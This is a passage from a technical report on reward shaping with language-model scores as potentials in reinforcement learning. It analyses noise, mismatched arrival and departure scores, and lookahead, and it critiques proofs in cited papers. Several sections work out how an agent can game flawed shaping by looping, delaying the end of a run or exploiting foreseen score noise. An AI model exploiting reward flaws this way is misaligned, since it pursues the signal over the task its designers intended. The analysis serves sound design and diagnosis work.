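For discounts close to 1, this variance is roughly σ²/(1 − γ), so the noise grows as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.99, the standard deviation is 9.97σ, about ten times that of a single score. If a model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, they add noise with a standard deviation of about 1 to the shaped return, which is as large as the whole reward for success in many tasks.

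To tell apart two policies whose true values differ by 0.1, a designer can run each policy n times and compare the averages. The standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.995/n), so two standard errors equal 0.1 at n = 796. With that many runs, the measured difference would exceed two standard errors only about half the time. Raising that rate to four times out of five would take about 1,600 runs of each policy. Both estimates include only the scorer's noise, so randomness in the task would raise them.

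The next table repeats this calculation for other discounts and for programs that use the average of 4 or 16 answers as each score. The assumed standard deviation of a single answer is 0.1.

| Discount γ | Standard deviation added by single answers | Runs per policy, single answers | Runs per policy, averages of 4 | Runs per policy, averages of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.31 | 76 | 19 | 5 |
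| 0.99 | 1.00 | 796 | 199 | 50 |
| 0.999 | 3.16 | 7,996 | 1,999 | 500 |

Averaging k answers divides the number of runs by k but multiplies the model calls in each run by k, so the total number of calls stays the same. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, derived a general rule for splitting a fixed budget between more runs and more accurate rewards so as to minimise an upper bound on the noise in learning. If the noise variance falls in inverse proportion to the budget for each run, as it does for averages of independent answers, all splits are equally good. If it falls faster, fewer runs with more accurate rewards are better. If it falls more slowly, or towards a floor above zero, it is better to do more runs and use as little of the budget as possible on each score. A floor would arise, for instance, if the program picked one wording of the prompt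 at random for each batch of answers, because the variation between wordings would remain however many answers the batch contained.

This rule considers only the resources used for scoring. When runs are slow or expensive, as with a real robot, averaging is better because it yields more information per run. More runs are better when the task itself is highly random, since better scores don't reduce that randomness.

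Storing the score drawn when the agent arrives in a state and reusing it when the agent leaves is better than either, because only the variance of D₀ remains. At γ = 0.99, this is about a hundredth of the variance under fresh draws, so distinguishing the two policies takes 8 runs of each instead of 796. Fresh draws are correct on average, but a designer who can store one number has little reason to use them.

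In Devlin and Kudenko's maze, the random potentials ranged from 0 to 50 and had a standard deviation of 14.4. If each potential were drawn again at departure instead of reused, a 41-step run without discounting would contain 81 independent draws. The noise in its shaped return would have a standard deviation of 9 × 14.4 = 130, more than the reward of 100 for reaching the goal.

### Why a plain policy gradient stays unbiased

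Many systems do not estimate action values at all but adjust the policy directly. REINFORCE, the simplest method of this kind, gives each available action a probability that depends on adjustable parameters θ. After a run, it changes the parameters in proportion to

Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) × (return from step t onward).

The factor ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in parameter space that makes the chosen action more likely. A high return moves the policy further in that direction than a low one. The sum, averaged over runs, points towards higher average return. An estimate is called unbiased if its average is correct.

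With fresh draws, for a given state and action at step t, the average shaped return from t onward is the average task return minus m(sₜ). The score gaps at later visits drop out of this average for the same reason as before. The term m(sₜ) is the same for every action. Because the action probabilities add up to 1, making one action more likely makes others less likely, and the directions that make each action more likely cancel when weighted by those probabilities. So m(sₜ) has no effect on average, and the noisy estimate has the same average as an estimate from the task reward alone.

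Timor and colleagues proved this for rewards with independent noise that averages zero. Shaping noise meets their assumptions if all draws are independent and equally variable, because each draw enters the reward of only one step. They also bounded the price. If each reward has noise variance σ_η², a run has H steps and the program averages K runs, the estimate's variance rises by at most

σ_η² H W² / (K(1 − γ)²),

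where W² measures how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to its parameters. For shaping, σ_η² is σ²(1 + γ²). The formula is an upper bound and can be far above the actual increase, but it has the expected form: more runs reduce the noise, while longer runs and less discounting raise it.

According to a companion result, a systematic error in the reward adds its own gradient, which more runs do not remove. Errors in the mean score add no gradient in potential-based form, because their discounted sum reduces to a constant fixed at the start of the run.

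The potential can still raise or lower the variance of the updates. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (2023) illustrates this with a one-step task, where shaping subtracts the starting state's potential from the reward. Suppose two actions with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 are equally likely. Without shaping, the parameter that favours the better action changes by 0.50 after a run with that action and by −0.45 after a run with the other. With a potential of 0.95, it changes by 0.025 in both cases, which is the average of the unshaped updates. With a potential of 3, it changes by −1.0 or 1.05, again with an average of 0.025. An overoptimistic potential thus adds variance even when the scores have no noise.

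More elaborate methods are less affected by the scorer's noise. PPO usually trains a second network, the critic, to predict the shaped return from each state. A good critic learns the average, which already includes −m(s), and the program compares each step's outcome with this prediction instead of adding up the rest of the run. If the comparison covers only one step, its noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4σ, against 10σ for whole runs at γ = 0.99. Many PPO programs use a weighted mixture of short and long comparisons, set by a parameter λ. At the common value λ = 0.95, the standard deviation is about 4.1σ. Shorter comparisons contain less noise from the scorer, but possible errors in the critic affect them more.

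Not every policy-gradient method preserves unbiasedness. GRPO, which is widely used to train language models on questions with checkable answers, samples a group of answers to the same question. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes how it scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Noise in the rewards increases that standard deviation, which shrinks the signal. In a group of eight answers, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 shrinks it by roughly 29% if four answers are right and by about 45% if only one is. Even though the noise averages zero, it changes the average update because it reduces the weight of hard questions more than that of easier ones. Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division, avoids this problem.

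### Training with artificial noise

The experiments closest to fresh-draw shaping add artificial zero-mean noise to the task reward. The noise helped in several of them.

Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation*, added Gaussian noise to every reward and gradually reduced it to zero during training. They tested two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC, on nine simulated tasks with walking robots, robot arms and robot hands, with five training runs for each setting. When the reward measured progress towards the goal, the noise raised the final average return of both algorithms on all nine tasks. PPO's return rose from 187 to 713 on AntFar, a locomotion task, but only from 63 to 69 on HandEgg, where a robot hand manipulates an egg.

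They attribute the gains to exploration, arguing that noisy rewards push the policy in random directions and can move it out of poor behavior. They compared three noise levels and found that the level affected the speed of learning more than the final policy, though they warn that too much noise can misdirect the agent. The design is gentler than fresh-draw shaping in one respect, because the noise fades out and the final policies come from training on clean or nearly clean rewards. In the SAC version, the program also saves each noise value with its step and only scales it down over time, so replaying a step doesn't draw a new error.

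In *ReDit*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025) added noise to the rewards that GRPO uses to train language models. The rewards were whole numbers, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The noise was either uniform between −0.05 and 0.05 or Gaussian with the same standard deviation, about 0.03. They trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models and measured the percentage of correct answers on three test sets.

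| Test set | GRPO | GRPO with Gaussian noise | GRPO with uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.07 | 90.76 | 90.46 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 48.01 | 52.55 | 51.96 |
| Geometry3K (geometry with diagrams) | 43.10 | 44.67 | 44.36 |

With noise, the models did as well after 1,000 training steps as they did without it after 9,000. The gain on GSM8K is small for a test of 1,319 questions, where sampling error alone is about 0.9 points for each accuracy figure. But the noise also raised three other algorithms' accuracy on that test by 1.6 to 1.8 points, and the gain on MATH is larger.

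Wei and colleagues prove that their noise leaves a plain policy gradient unbiased, but the noise has a further effect in GRPO. When all answers in a group earn the same reward, GRPO normally learns nothing from them. With noise, the rewards differ slightly, and dividing by their tiny standard deviation produces updates of ordinary size in random directions, however small the noise is. This acts as exploration, like the noise in the robot experiments. It can't fully explain the gains from noise, since Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation and still improved from 86.1% to 87.7%.

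Wei and colleagues also argue that noise speeds up learning because it increases the variance of the rewards. They rely on *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which proves that learning is slow when a reward barely separates the answers a model is likely to give. But Razin and colleagues measure variance between the rewards of different answers, and they warn against confusing it with noise in the gradient estimates. Noise drawn independently for every reward leaves each answer's average reward unchanged, so it doesn't help separate the answers. Likewise, a potential can guide the agent through a clear difference in mean score between good and bad states, but random variation around those means adds no guidance.

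Two other results from *ReDit* are more relevant to language-model scores. Noise ten times as large, with a standard deviation of about 0.29, reduced performance. And when Wei and colleagues replaced the whole-number rewards with a reward model's continuous scores between 0 and 1, adding noise had no visible effect on learning speed or the final result. Scores used for shaping are often continuous too, so a designer should not expect resampling to help as it did with right-or-wrong rewards.

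Evidence on how much noise learning can tolerate is less detailed. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests agents on simulated locomotion tasks and adds Gaussian noise to every zero or negative reward. The variance of the noise hardly affected performance, so the experiments fix the variance at 0.1 and change only the mean. *Bayesian policy gradient and actor-critic algorithms* (2026), which first appeared in 2016, measures the error in the gradient estimate. On a small control problem, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 1 to each reward increased this error only slightly.

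A small increase there is consistent with the estimate of 800 runs. The policy in that control problem chose its actions with a standard deviation of 1, so returns already varied widely between runs and the extra noise was a modest share of the total. In a nearly deterministic task with a single reward at the end, almost all the noise can come from the scorer. Resampling scores also adds more variance than putting independent noise on each reward, because each shaping term uses two scores. Over a run of T steps without discounting, independent noise on each reward adds a variance of Tσ², while fresh scores add (2T − 1)σ².

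Training on wrong answer keys has produced a much more pessimistic result. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes earlier claims that this kind of training tolerates noise, on the grounds that the supposedly noisy data still contained correct labels. With a truly noisy dataset, two techniques meant to stabilise training did no better than basic GRPO. A wrong answer key repeats the same error every time the question comes up, so it shifts the average reward and more samples don't correct it, whereas an error that repeats at every use of a potential would cancel.

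## When a state's average score differs between its two uses

Fresh draws preserve the ranking of policies only because a state's arrival and departure scores have the same average. Ordinary design choices can break that condition, such as a prompt that changes while the agent is in a state, or an error handler that treats the two calls differently. Write a(s) for the average arrival score of a state, d(s) for its average departure score and g(s) = a(s) − d(s) for the average gap. The average shaped return of a policy is then

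average task return − average of D₀ + average of Σ γᵗ g(sₜ), for t ≥ 1.

The last sum depends on which states the policy visits, so it can change which policy is best. More runs don't correct this, because they only give a more precise estimate of the distorted average.

### Harmless and harmful shifts

A step from s to s′ has the average shaped reward

R + γa(s′) − d(s) = [R + γd(s′) − d(s)] + γg(s′).

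The part in brackets is ordinary shaping with d as the potential, which leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The rest is a bonus of γg(s′) for entering s′. A task shaped with unequal averages therefore has the same optimal policies as the original task with this bonus added.

Anything that shifts both of a state's averages equally leaves g(s) unchanged and becomes part of the potential. The table shows a shift of 0.15 applied to the right-hand state of the two-route example. The left route has a shaped return of 0.70 in every row.

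| Shift in the right-hand state | Average arrival score | Average departure score | Gap | Right: average shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.61 |
| Both uses | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.61 |
| Arrival only | 0.95 | 0.80 | +0.15 | 0.745 |
| Departure only | 0.80 | 0.95 | −0.15 | 0.475 |

The agent goes right only when the shift affects arrival alone. The gap adds 0.9g to the value of going right, and going left is otherwise better by 0.09, so the agent switches to going right once g exceeds 0.1. If both states have gaps, it switches when the right-hand gap exceeds the left-hand one by more than 0.1.

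Variation in how the program queries the model is harmless if each variant is equally likely at both uses. For example, if a hosting service sends each call at random to one of two model versions, both averages are the same mixture. But if a designer uses a large model on arrival and a small one on departure to save money, any systematic difference between the two models' scores becomes a bonus or a penalty.

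### Gaps and the length of a run

If every state has the same gap, the gap changes nothing in the two-route example, because both routes pass through exactly one intermediate state. It would also change nothing in Müller and Kudenko's robot tasks, where every run lasts a fixed 500 or 280 steps.

The result is different when the agent decides how long a run lasts. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 can finish at any step for a reward of 1 or keep moving for no reward. With a gap of 0.02 per visit, looping forever is worth 0.02 × 0.99/(1 − 0.99) = 1.98, while finishing at once is worth 1. Both figures leave out −D₀, which is the same for either choice. Even waiting one step before finishing raises the return from 1 to 0.99 × (1 + 0.02) = 1.0098. Waiting is better than finishing at once whenever the gap exceeds (1 − γ)/γ = 0.0101, or about 1% of the reward.

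A time limit does not remove this incentive. With a limit of 100 steps, the agent can collect 1.25 in gaps and still finish on the last step for a discounted reward of 0.37, which brings the total to 1.62.

A negative gap favors shorter runs. With a gap of −0.02 per visit, a goal 100 steps away is worth 0.37 in the true task, but the gaps along the way subtract 1.25, so the agent does better by ending the run at once with a reward of 0.

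Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, found a similar flaw in reward functions that a language model writes as code, which often give the agent too much shaping reward. They point out that repeated bonuses can favour longer runs or delay their end. Their program raises a warning when the average shaped reward is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds in fewer than 20% of runs. A designer who uses language-model scores as potentials could watch for the same pattern, although the program gave false alarms in some environments.

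### How much true return a gap can cost

Let η be the largest average gap at any visit, ignoring its sign. For any policy, the gaps then change the average return by at most

γη + γ²η + γ³η + … = ηγ/(1 − γ).

Compare the policy that is best in the original task with the one that is best after shaping. In the worst case, the gaps lower the return of the first by this amount and raise that of the second by the same amount. The second can therefore win under shaping only if its true return is lower by no more than

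2ηγ/(1 − γ).

The same bound follows from a more general result. *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs (2024)* includes a lemma about two reward functions that differ by at most ε for every state and action. The best policy for one loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) when evaluated with the other. Apart from the potential-based part, the rewards here differ by at most ε = γη.

In the two-route example, the sum stops after its first term and the bound is 2 × 0.9 × η = 1.8η. The loss can reach this bound. If the right-hand gap is just above 0.05 and the left-hand gap is just below −0.05, the agent goes right and loses 0.09, which is 1.8 × 0.05.

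Longer runs require smaller average gaps. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1, every average gap must be below 0.0056 at γ = 0.9, below 0.0005 at γ = 0.99 and below 0.00005 at γ = 0.999. In the looping example, the gap is 0.02 and the bound is 3.96. The agent there loses the entire reward of 1, so the bound is too loose to be a useful estimate of the loss, but it correctly indicates that a gap of 0.02 is not safe.

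When the agent cannot change the length of a run, a gap common to all states adds the same amount to every policy's return. The difference between the largest and smallest gaps can then replace the factor 2η in the bound. In a task that never ends, with γ = 0.99 and gaps between 0.018 and 0.022, this lowers the bound from 4.36 to 0.40.

### Subgoals that change between arrival and departure

The system of Hounwanou and colleagues has gaps that do not come from randomness at all. A language model first splits the task into a list of subgoals. It then rates how close the agent is to completing the current one, and the potential Φ(s, g) is that rating times a constant c. As printed, their algorithm handles each step in this order:

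1. The agent acts and enters a new state.
2. The program adds γ times the new state's score for the current subgoal, and subtracts the previous state's score for the same subgoal.
3. The program checks whether the agent has completed the subgoal and, if so, moves on to the next one.

On the following step, the program subtracts the state's score for the new subgoal, although it added the score for the old one. If the switch happens in state sₜ, the shaped return keeps the term

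γᵗ [Φ(sₜ, old subgoal) − Φ(sₜ, new subgoal)].

A state in which the agent has just completed a subgoal should score near 1 for that subgoal and much lower for the next, so the gap is large and positive. In the two-route example, suppose reaching the right-hand state completes the first subgoal, and the model scores that state 1.0 for the first subgoal and 0.4 for the second. The gap is 0.60, so with c = 1, the shaped return for going right becomes 0.61 + 0.9 × 0.60 = 1.15. Going left completes no subgoal, so its return stays at 0.70 and the agent goes right.

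Hounwanou and colleagues claim that any bounded potential preserves the optimal policies under any switching rule that depends only on the state and the subgoal. Their proof applies the 1999 theorem to state-subgoal pairs, for which the shaping term must be γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g), where g′ is the subgoal when the agent next acts. Their term uses g in both places, so it telescopes only while the subgoal stays the same. The claim is therefore false for the algorithm as printed, even if the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

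The leftover term rewards the agent for completing subgoals, which can do harm when some of them lie off the best route. Hounwanou and colleagues tested their planner on 20 grid-world tasks, and its plans averaged 8.0 subgoals, of which 5.3 matched nothing in a reference plan written by hand. An agent could earn a bonus for each of these detours.

Replanning creates further switches because the algorithm requests a revised plan at regular intervals. An agent could nearly complete a subgoal and then wait for a new plan to replace it. If each replacement lowered the score by 0.6 and one came every 20 steps, the agent would gain a discounted total of 2.70 at γ = 0.99, again more than a reward of 1 for finishing.

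The two experiments could not have revealed the problem, because the numerical check had no subgoals and the training run had shaping switched off. The program also never counted a subgoal as completed in that run, because its completion check looked for phrases such as "unlock the door" and the plans contained instructions such as "Turn left to face east again".

Updating the subgoal before scoring the new state, and then scoring that state for the new subgoal, fixes the mismatch. *PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for robot tasks written in a formal logic. An automaton tracks which stage q of the task the agent has reached, and the shaping term is γΦ(s′, q′) − Φ(s, q). Because the stage is then part of the state, the ordinary shaping theorem applies.

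Alternatively, the program can store a state's score on arrival and subtract that same score on departure, even if the subgoal has changed. A cache that looks up scores by prompt would not be enough, because the two subgoals have different prompts.

Correct pairing can still make learning awkward. Suppose the agent's score rises to 0.9 as it approaches a subgoal, and the state in which it completes the subgoal scores 0.1 for the next one. At γ = 0.99, the shaping reward at the moment of success is 0.99 × 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.80. The optimal policy is safe, but the agent gets a penalty for doing the right thing and has to learn that it pays off later. A better potential also counts completed subgoals, for instance

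Φ = (number completed + score for the current subgoal) / total number.

With four subgoals, completing the first then raises the potential from 0.225 to 0.275, and the shaping reward is about +0.05.

*STO-RL (2026)*, a method for learning from recorded data, also includes progress through a list of subgoals in its potential. The potential is −(t/T)(1/k), where t is the current step, T is the maximum length of a run and k is the agent's position in the list. Both the subgoal and the step count must match at a state's two uses. If a program scored arrivals with the previous step's count, the state's two scores would differ by 1/(Tk) on every visit. With T = 50, that is 0.02 during the first subgoal, the same gap as in the looping example.

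Some systems reward subgoals without claiming invariance. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) say they use a pragmatic form of shaping instead of the classical one. Their training method, which rewards milestones, raised a 12-billion-parameter model's success rate on web-browsing tasks from 6.4% to 43.0%. As with Zhao and colleagues' two-discount method, the result depends on how good the milestones are.

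### Prompts that include the previous step

When the agent arrives in a state, the program has just observed a move, so the prompt naturally describes that move. The prompt used when the agent leaves may describe only the state. The average arrival score then depends on how the agent got there, unlike the average departure score.

Suppose the model adds 0.1 to its rating when the prompt mentions a step toward the goal, but doesn't change its rating when the prompt mentions a step away. An agent that steps back and forth then gains an extra 0.1 on every second step. At γ = 0.99, the discounted total is 0.1 × 0.9801/(1 − 0.9801) = 4.93. The agent keeps stepping back and forth for the same reason the bicycle rider rode in circles, which is that progress earns a bonus and moving away carries no matching penalty.

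When a prompt shows both states of a step side by side, the state the agent enters comes second in that prompt but first in the prompt for the next step. A model with the order bias that Müller and Kudenko measured, which favours the second item, could therefore rate almost every state higher on arrival than on departure. This nearly constant gap would give the agent a reason to prolong the run.

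Including history in the arrival and departure prompts does no harm if both contain the same history. The previous action then counts as part of the state, and visits that follow different actions have different potentials. Wang, Gooding and colleagues define their web agent's state this way, as the current page and all earlier actions. A program that builds one text description on arrival and reuses it in the departure prompt meets the condition.

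### Model updates during a run

If the model is updated while the agent is in a state, the state's average score differs between its two uses unless the program has saved the arrival score. Without a saved score, the damage depends on how often updates occur.

If the timing of updates is unrelated to where the agent is, an update every 4,000 steps that raises a state's score by 0.2 creates an average gap of −0.2/4,000 = −0.00005. At γ = 0.99, gaps no larger than this can reduce true return by at most 0.01. A network that trains after every step is a greater concern, even though each change is smaller. If its scores rise by 0.001 per step, every visit has a gap of −0.001 and the bound is 0.20.

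### Saved steps in a replay buffer

Many algorithms save each step with its reward in a replay buffer and learn from it repeatedly. If the potential later changes, they can keep the step's old scores or recompute them.

Bahrpeyma warns against recomputing only the arrival score. The shaping term becomes γΦ_new(s′) − Φ_old(s), and each state has a gap equal to its new score minus its old one, so the agent gets a bonus for entering states whose scores have risen. In the two-route example, if the right-hand state's score has risen from 0.6 to 0.8 since the program saved the steps, the first step on that route has a shaped reward of 0.52 and the second 0.30. Their discounted total is 0.79, so the agent goes right. Neither the theorem for fixed potentials nor the one for changing potentials covers this case.

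Keeping both old scores reproduces the rewards the agent received, and the scores cancel within each original run. But a learner that samples from the buffer combines steps from different periods. Bahrpeyma notes that such a batch is not a run over which the scores cancel.

In the two-route example, suppose the agent tries left while the start has a score of 0.3, and the saved steps give that route a value of 0.60. After an update lowers the start's score to 0.1, the agent tries right and records a value of 0.71, so right wrongly looks better. When the start's score varied at random from run to run, more runs of each route corrected this kind of error. Here the agent has little reason to try left again, and replaying the saved steps repeats the error as long as the buffer holds only old steps for that route.

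Recomputing both scores with the current potential avoids this. Every saved step then belongs to the same shaped task, which the 1999 theorem guarantees has the same optimal policies as the original. When the potential is updated, the correct action values shift by Φ_old(s) − Φ_new(s). This shift is the same for every action in a state, so the learner has to adjust its estimates, but the correct ranking of actions does not change.

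Bahrpeyma leaves open whether Müller and Kudenko's system recomputes one potential or both. In their pseudocode, the program recomputes the saved shaping rewards with the updated network. Their formula for those rewards contains both potentials, so the program probably replaces both. If so, their guarantee depends on the theorem for fixed potentials, applied again after each update, and not on the theorem they cite, which is for changing potentials.

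Recomputation takes little compute for a small network but a lot for a language model. A buffer of 100,000 steps would need about 100,000 new calls after each update, even if the program scored each state once and used the result for both neighbouring steps. Bahrpeyma suggests updating the potential only at set intervals and emptying the buffer each time, which wastes data but avoids mixing versions of the potential. He found no controlled study that compares these options.

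### Malformed and out-of-range answers

Language models sometimes return a number outside the permitted range, or text where the program expects a number. Hounwanou and colleagues force scores into the range from 0 to 1. They warn that if more than about 1% of answers are malformed or out of range, the shaping is no longer strictly potential-based.

That threshold does not match the condition on averages. Clipping scores to the same range at both uses is harmless, however often it happens, and so is replacing malformed answers with a fixed value. If half of all answers for a state are malformed at both uses and the program scores them as 0, the state's average score is half what it would otherwise be at each use, so the gap between the two averages is still zero.

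Unequal failure rates can be harmful even when they are low. Suppose departure prompts are longer and fail 10% of the time, arrival prompts fail 2% of the time, and the fallback score is 0. A state with an ordinary score of 0.8 then averages 0.784 on arrival and 0.72 on departure. The gap of 0.064 is too small to reverse the choice of route in the two-route example, but it is more than six times the gap at which delay becomes advantageous in the looping example. If only departure prompts failed, and only 1% of the time, the gap would be 0.008, just below that threshold.

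Reusing the last valid score when a call fails also makes the two averages differ, even if calls fail equally often on arrival and departure. The reused score usually belongs to the previous state on arrival and to the current state on departure. If 5% of calls fail, a state with score 0.8 that follows one with score 0.2 averages about 0.03 lower on arrival than on departure.

Another common choice is to skip the shaping term when an answer is malformed. This is safe if failures are equally likely on every step, because on average it multiplies all potentials by the same factor. If failures are more likely on some steps, the agent can gain by leaving high-scoring states on steps where the subtraction is likely to be skipped. In the two-route example, the right-hand route looks better if the term is skipped on more than one in eight of the steps that leave the right-hand state.

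A program avoids all of these gaps if it fixes a state's score when the agent arrives, whether that score is a valid answer or a fallback, and subtracts the same score when the agent leaves.

### Scores for final states

Saving the arrival score does not help with the last state of a run, because the agent never leaves it. Unless the program sets this state's potential to zero, as the first section explained, it in effect adds the model's score for the state to the task reward.

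In the two-route example, the final state's score would have weight γ² = 0.81. If the model gives both outcomes the same score, both routes gain equally and their ranking doesn't change. But if it scores the right-hand outcome more than 0.09/0.81 = 0.11 above the left-hand one, the agent goes right.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, treat this leftover score as policy-invariant shaping. They train language models on questions with checkable answers and use a second model to rate the quality of the reasoning. A wrong answer earns 0, and a right answer earns 0.8 plus 0.2 times the rating, which lies between 0 and 1.

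The paper states that this reward preserves the set of optimal policies. Its proof takes the rating as the potential, sets it to zero for the bare question, and adds up the discounted shaping terms over the response. For a right answer, the sum reduces to γᵀ times the rating of the complete response, where T is the response's length, and the paper uses this term as the bonus. The proof then applies the 1999 theorem, which requires the same term to be zero for runs that end.

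If it had been zero, the shaping over a whole response would also add up to zero. The training method uses only one total reward per response, so training would have been the same as ordinary training on right and wrong answers. Any benefit of the rating must therefore come from the term that breaks invariance.

If only correctness is rewarded, two policies that always answer correctly are equally good, however they reason. Under the new reward, a right answer rated 0.9 earns 0.98 and one rated 0.5 earns 0.90, so the set of optimal policies shrinks. If a model could choose the best response to each question separately, it would still answer correctly wherever it could, because a wrong answer gets zero reward.

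A real model has to use the same parameters for all questions, so it may face a trade-off between accuracy and ratings. A model with 80% accuracy and an average rating of 0.4 for its right answers earns 0.8 × 0.88 = 0.704, while one with 75% accuracy and an average rating of 0.9 earns 0.75 × 0.98 = 0.735. The new reward would favour the less accurate model.

This did not happen in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Compared with training on correctness alone, adding the rating raised the average score of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 27.9% to 31.8% on science and general reasoning tests and from 20.4% to 24.2% on mathematics. Two Qwen models also improved on both sets of tests. The bonus seems to be useful guidance in this setting, but the evidence for that comes from these measurements, not from the theorem.

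## When the agent can foresee or influence the noise

An agent that knows before it acts which draws will be high can gain from the noise, even when a state's arrival and departure scores have the same average. The equal-means proof ruled this out by assuming that the program draws a state's arrival score after the agent has committed to entering that state.

### Scores the agent has already seen

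An agent that remembers every past score could still try to benefit from timing, even if those scores do not help it predict the next one. For instance, it could revisit states until it is ahead and then end the run.

The agent can't profit from the noise by choosing when to end the run, because it has to commit to each visit before the program draws the scores for it. Let Iₜ be 1 if the agent makes visit t and 0 if the run has already ended. Earlier choices settle Iₜ before the draws, so γᵗIₜ(Aₜ − Dₜ) averages zero for every t, and so does the sum over all visits. This is the optional-stopping argument, best known for showing that a gambler can't make a fair game profitable by choosing when to quit.

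For example, let each gap be +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability, without discounting. The agent stops as soon as it is ahead, or after three visits. Of the eight equally likely sequences of gaps, five leave it 0.1 ahead, two leave it 0.1 behind, and one leaves it 0.3 behind, so the average is zero. The argument needs a discount below 1 or some limit on the length of runs. Without either, the agent could keep going until it was ahead, which would be certain to happen eventually.

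Seeing the current state's departure score before acting does not help the agent either. The program subtracts that score whatever the agent does next, even if it stays where it is, so the reward for every action drops by the same amount.

### Scores the agent sees in advance

The arrival scores of the states the agent could enter next are different, because its choice decides which of them it collects. In the two-route example, let the scores vary around their means with a standard deviation of σ = 0.1, and let the agent see both arrival scores before it moves. Write e_L and e_R for the errors in the left and right arrival scores. The departure scores are still unknown and average to their means, so the agent can expect

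left: 0.70 + 0.9e_L, right: 0.61 + 0.9e_R.

Going right is better when e_R − e_L exceeds 0.09/0.9 = 0.1. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √2 = 0.141. The threshold is 0.71 standard deviations above zero, so the agent takes the worse route in about 24% of its runs.

The next table repeats the calculation for other noise levels, ignoring the limits of the scale at 0 and 1.

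| Standard deviation of a score | Runs on the right | Average task return | Average shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.900 | 0.700 |
| 0.05 | 8% | 0.893 | 0.702 |
| 0.1 | 24% | 0.878 | 0.718 |
| 0.2 | 36% | 0.867 | 0.763 |

Policies that ignore the scores keep their order after shaping, with always going left still averaging 0.70 and always going right 0.61. But the policy that checks the scores first has a higher shaped average than both, although it gets less reward in the real task than always going left. The damage is greater with the yes-or-no judge from the section on fresh draws. The agent then goes right whenever the judge outputs yes for the right state and no for the left, which happens in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of runs.

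*The Value of Reward Lookahead in Reinforcement Learning* (Merlis, Baudry and Perchet, 2024) compares the best lookahead policy, which sees rewards before acting, with the best ordinary policy, which knows only the average rewards. Lookahead helps most with long-shot rewards, which are very high but very rare. In one example, the agent can wait at the entrance to a branching set of paths. An agent with lookahead waits until it can enter just in time to collect a large reward, while an ordinary agent has no reason to wait. This incentive to wait carries over to shaping noise, but the paper's ratios comparing the two policies do not, because they assume rewards that are never negative.

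Suppose that in the looping example of the previous section, where γ = 0.99 and finishing earns 1, the agent always has two states to move to and sees both arrival scores before choosing. The scores have equal means and a standard deviation of σ = 0.1. The higher of the two exceeds the mean by 0.056 on average. Collecting that surplus forever is worth 0.056 × 99 = 5.6, so the agent never finishes. A standard deviation of 0.018 is enough to make looping forever better than finishing at once.

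An agent can exploit a score only if it sees the score before acting, so a policy that takes only the state as input cannot exploit it. Learning methods also differ in whether they would use this information. *Reinforcement Learning with Lookahead Information* (Merlis, 2024) presents algorithms for agents that see rewards or transitions before acting. These algorithms plan with the whole observed distribution of these outcomes, whereas standard methods use only estimated averages.

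Storing the score removes the problem, because e_L and e_R then cancel on departure.

### Errors that persist

An agent can sometimes predict a score without seeing it. A scorer's errors may persist for a while, for instance if its prompt contains example ratings that the program replaces one at a time. Suppose the error in a state's score shrinks on average by a factor ρ from each use to the next. If the last score was too high by e, the next arrival score will be too high by ρe on average and the departure score after it by ρ²e. The agent can then expect a gap of

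ρe − ρ²e = ρ(1 − ρ)e.

The gap is zero at ρ = 0, where past errors don't help predict the next one, and at ρ = 1, where the same error occurs at both uses and cancels. It is largest at ρ = 0.5, at a quarter of the last error.

This is a much weaker advantage than seeing the draws. To reverse the choice in the two-route example, the last score of the right-hand state would have to be 0.4 too high, or four standard deviations at σ = 0.1. In the looping example, however, an expected gap of 0.0101 is enough to make one more step worthwhile. An error of +0.04 produces that gap, and at σ = 0.1 about a third of errors are +0.04 or higher. To use this, the agent needs some memory of past scores, which a language-model agent has if its rewards appear in its context.

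### Planners that reuse their own scores

A planner simulates possible next steps before the agent takes one. If it uses the language model to rate each candidate state, the program may save calls by reusing the chosen state's rating as the arrival score. That rating was selected for being high, while the state's departure score is a new draw. With σ = 0.1 and equally good candidates, the arrival score exceeds the departure score by an average of 0.06 for 2 candidates, 0.10 for 4 and 0.18 for 16.

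Planners that search further ahead have more draws to choose from. *Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Lookahead Information Via Adaptive Batching* (2026) defines such an agent's information as the actual rewards and transitions that every possible policy would encounter within a given number of steps. A planner that keeps a whole tree of ratings and later uses them as rewards has this knowledge of the noise.

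The program can avoid the gap by using the planner's rating again when the agent leaves the state, or by using the rating only for planning and drawing new scores for the reward. With new scores, the planner can use its ratings to estimate a state's mean score but not to predict the noise in the reward. Choosing the highest of several noisy ratings can still lead to poor plans, as a later section discusses.

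Resetting the random seed at the start of every run gives the agent similar knowledge without a planner. Each model call then uses the same random numbers as the corresponding call in the previous run. If one route always gets a lucky arrival score, the agent can learn this by trial and error.

### Runs that end on a high score

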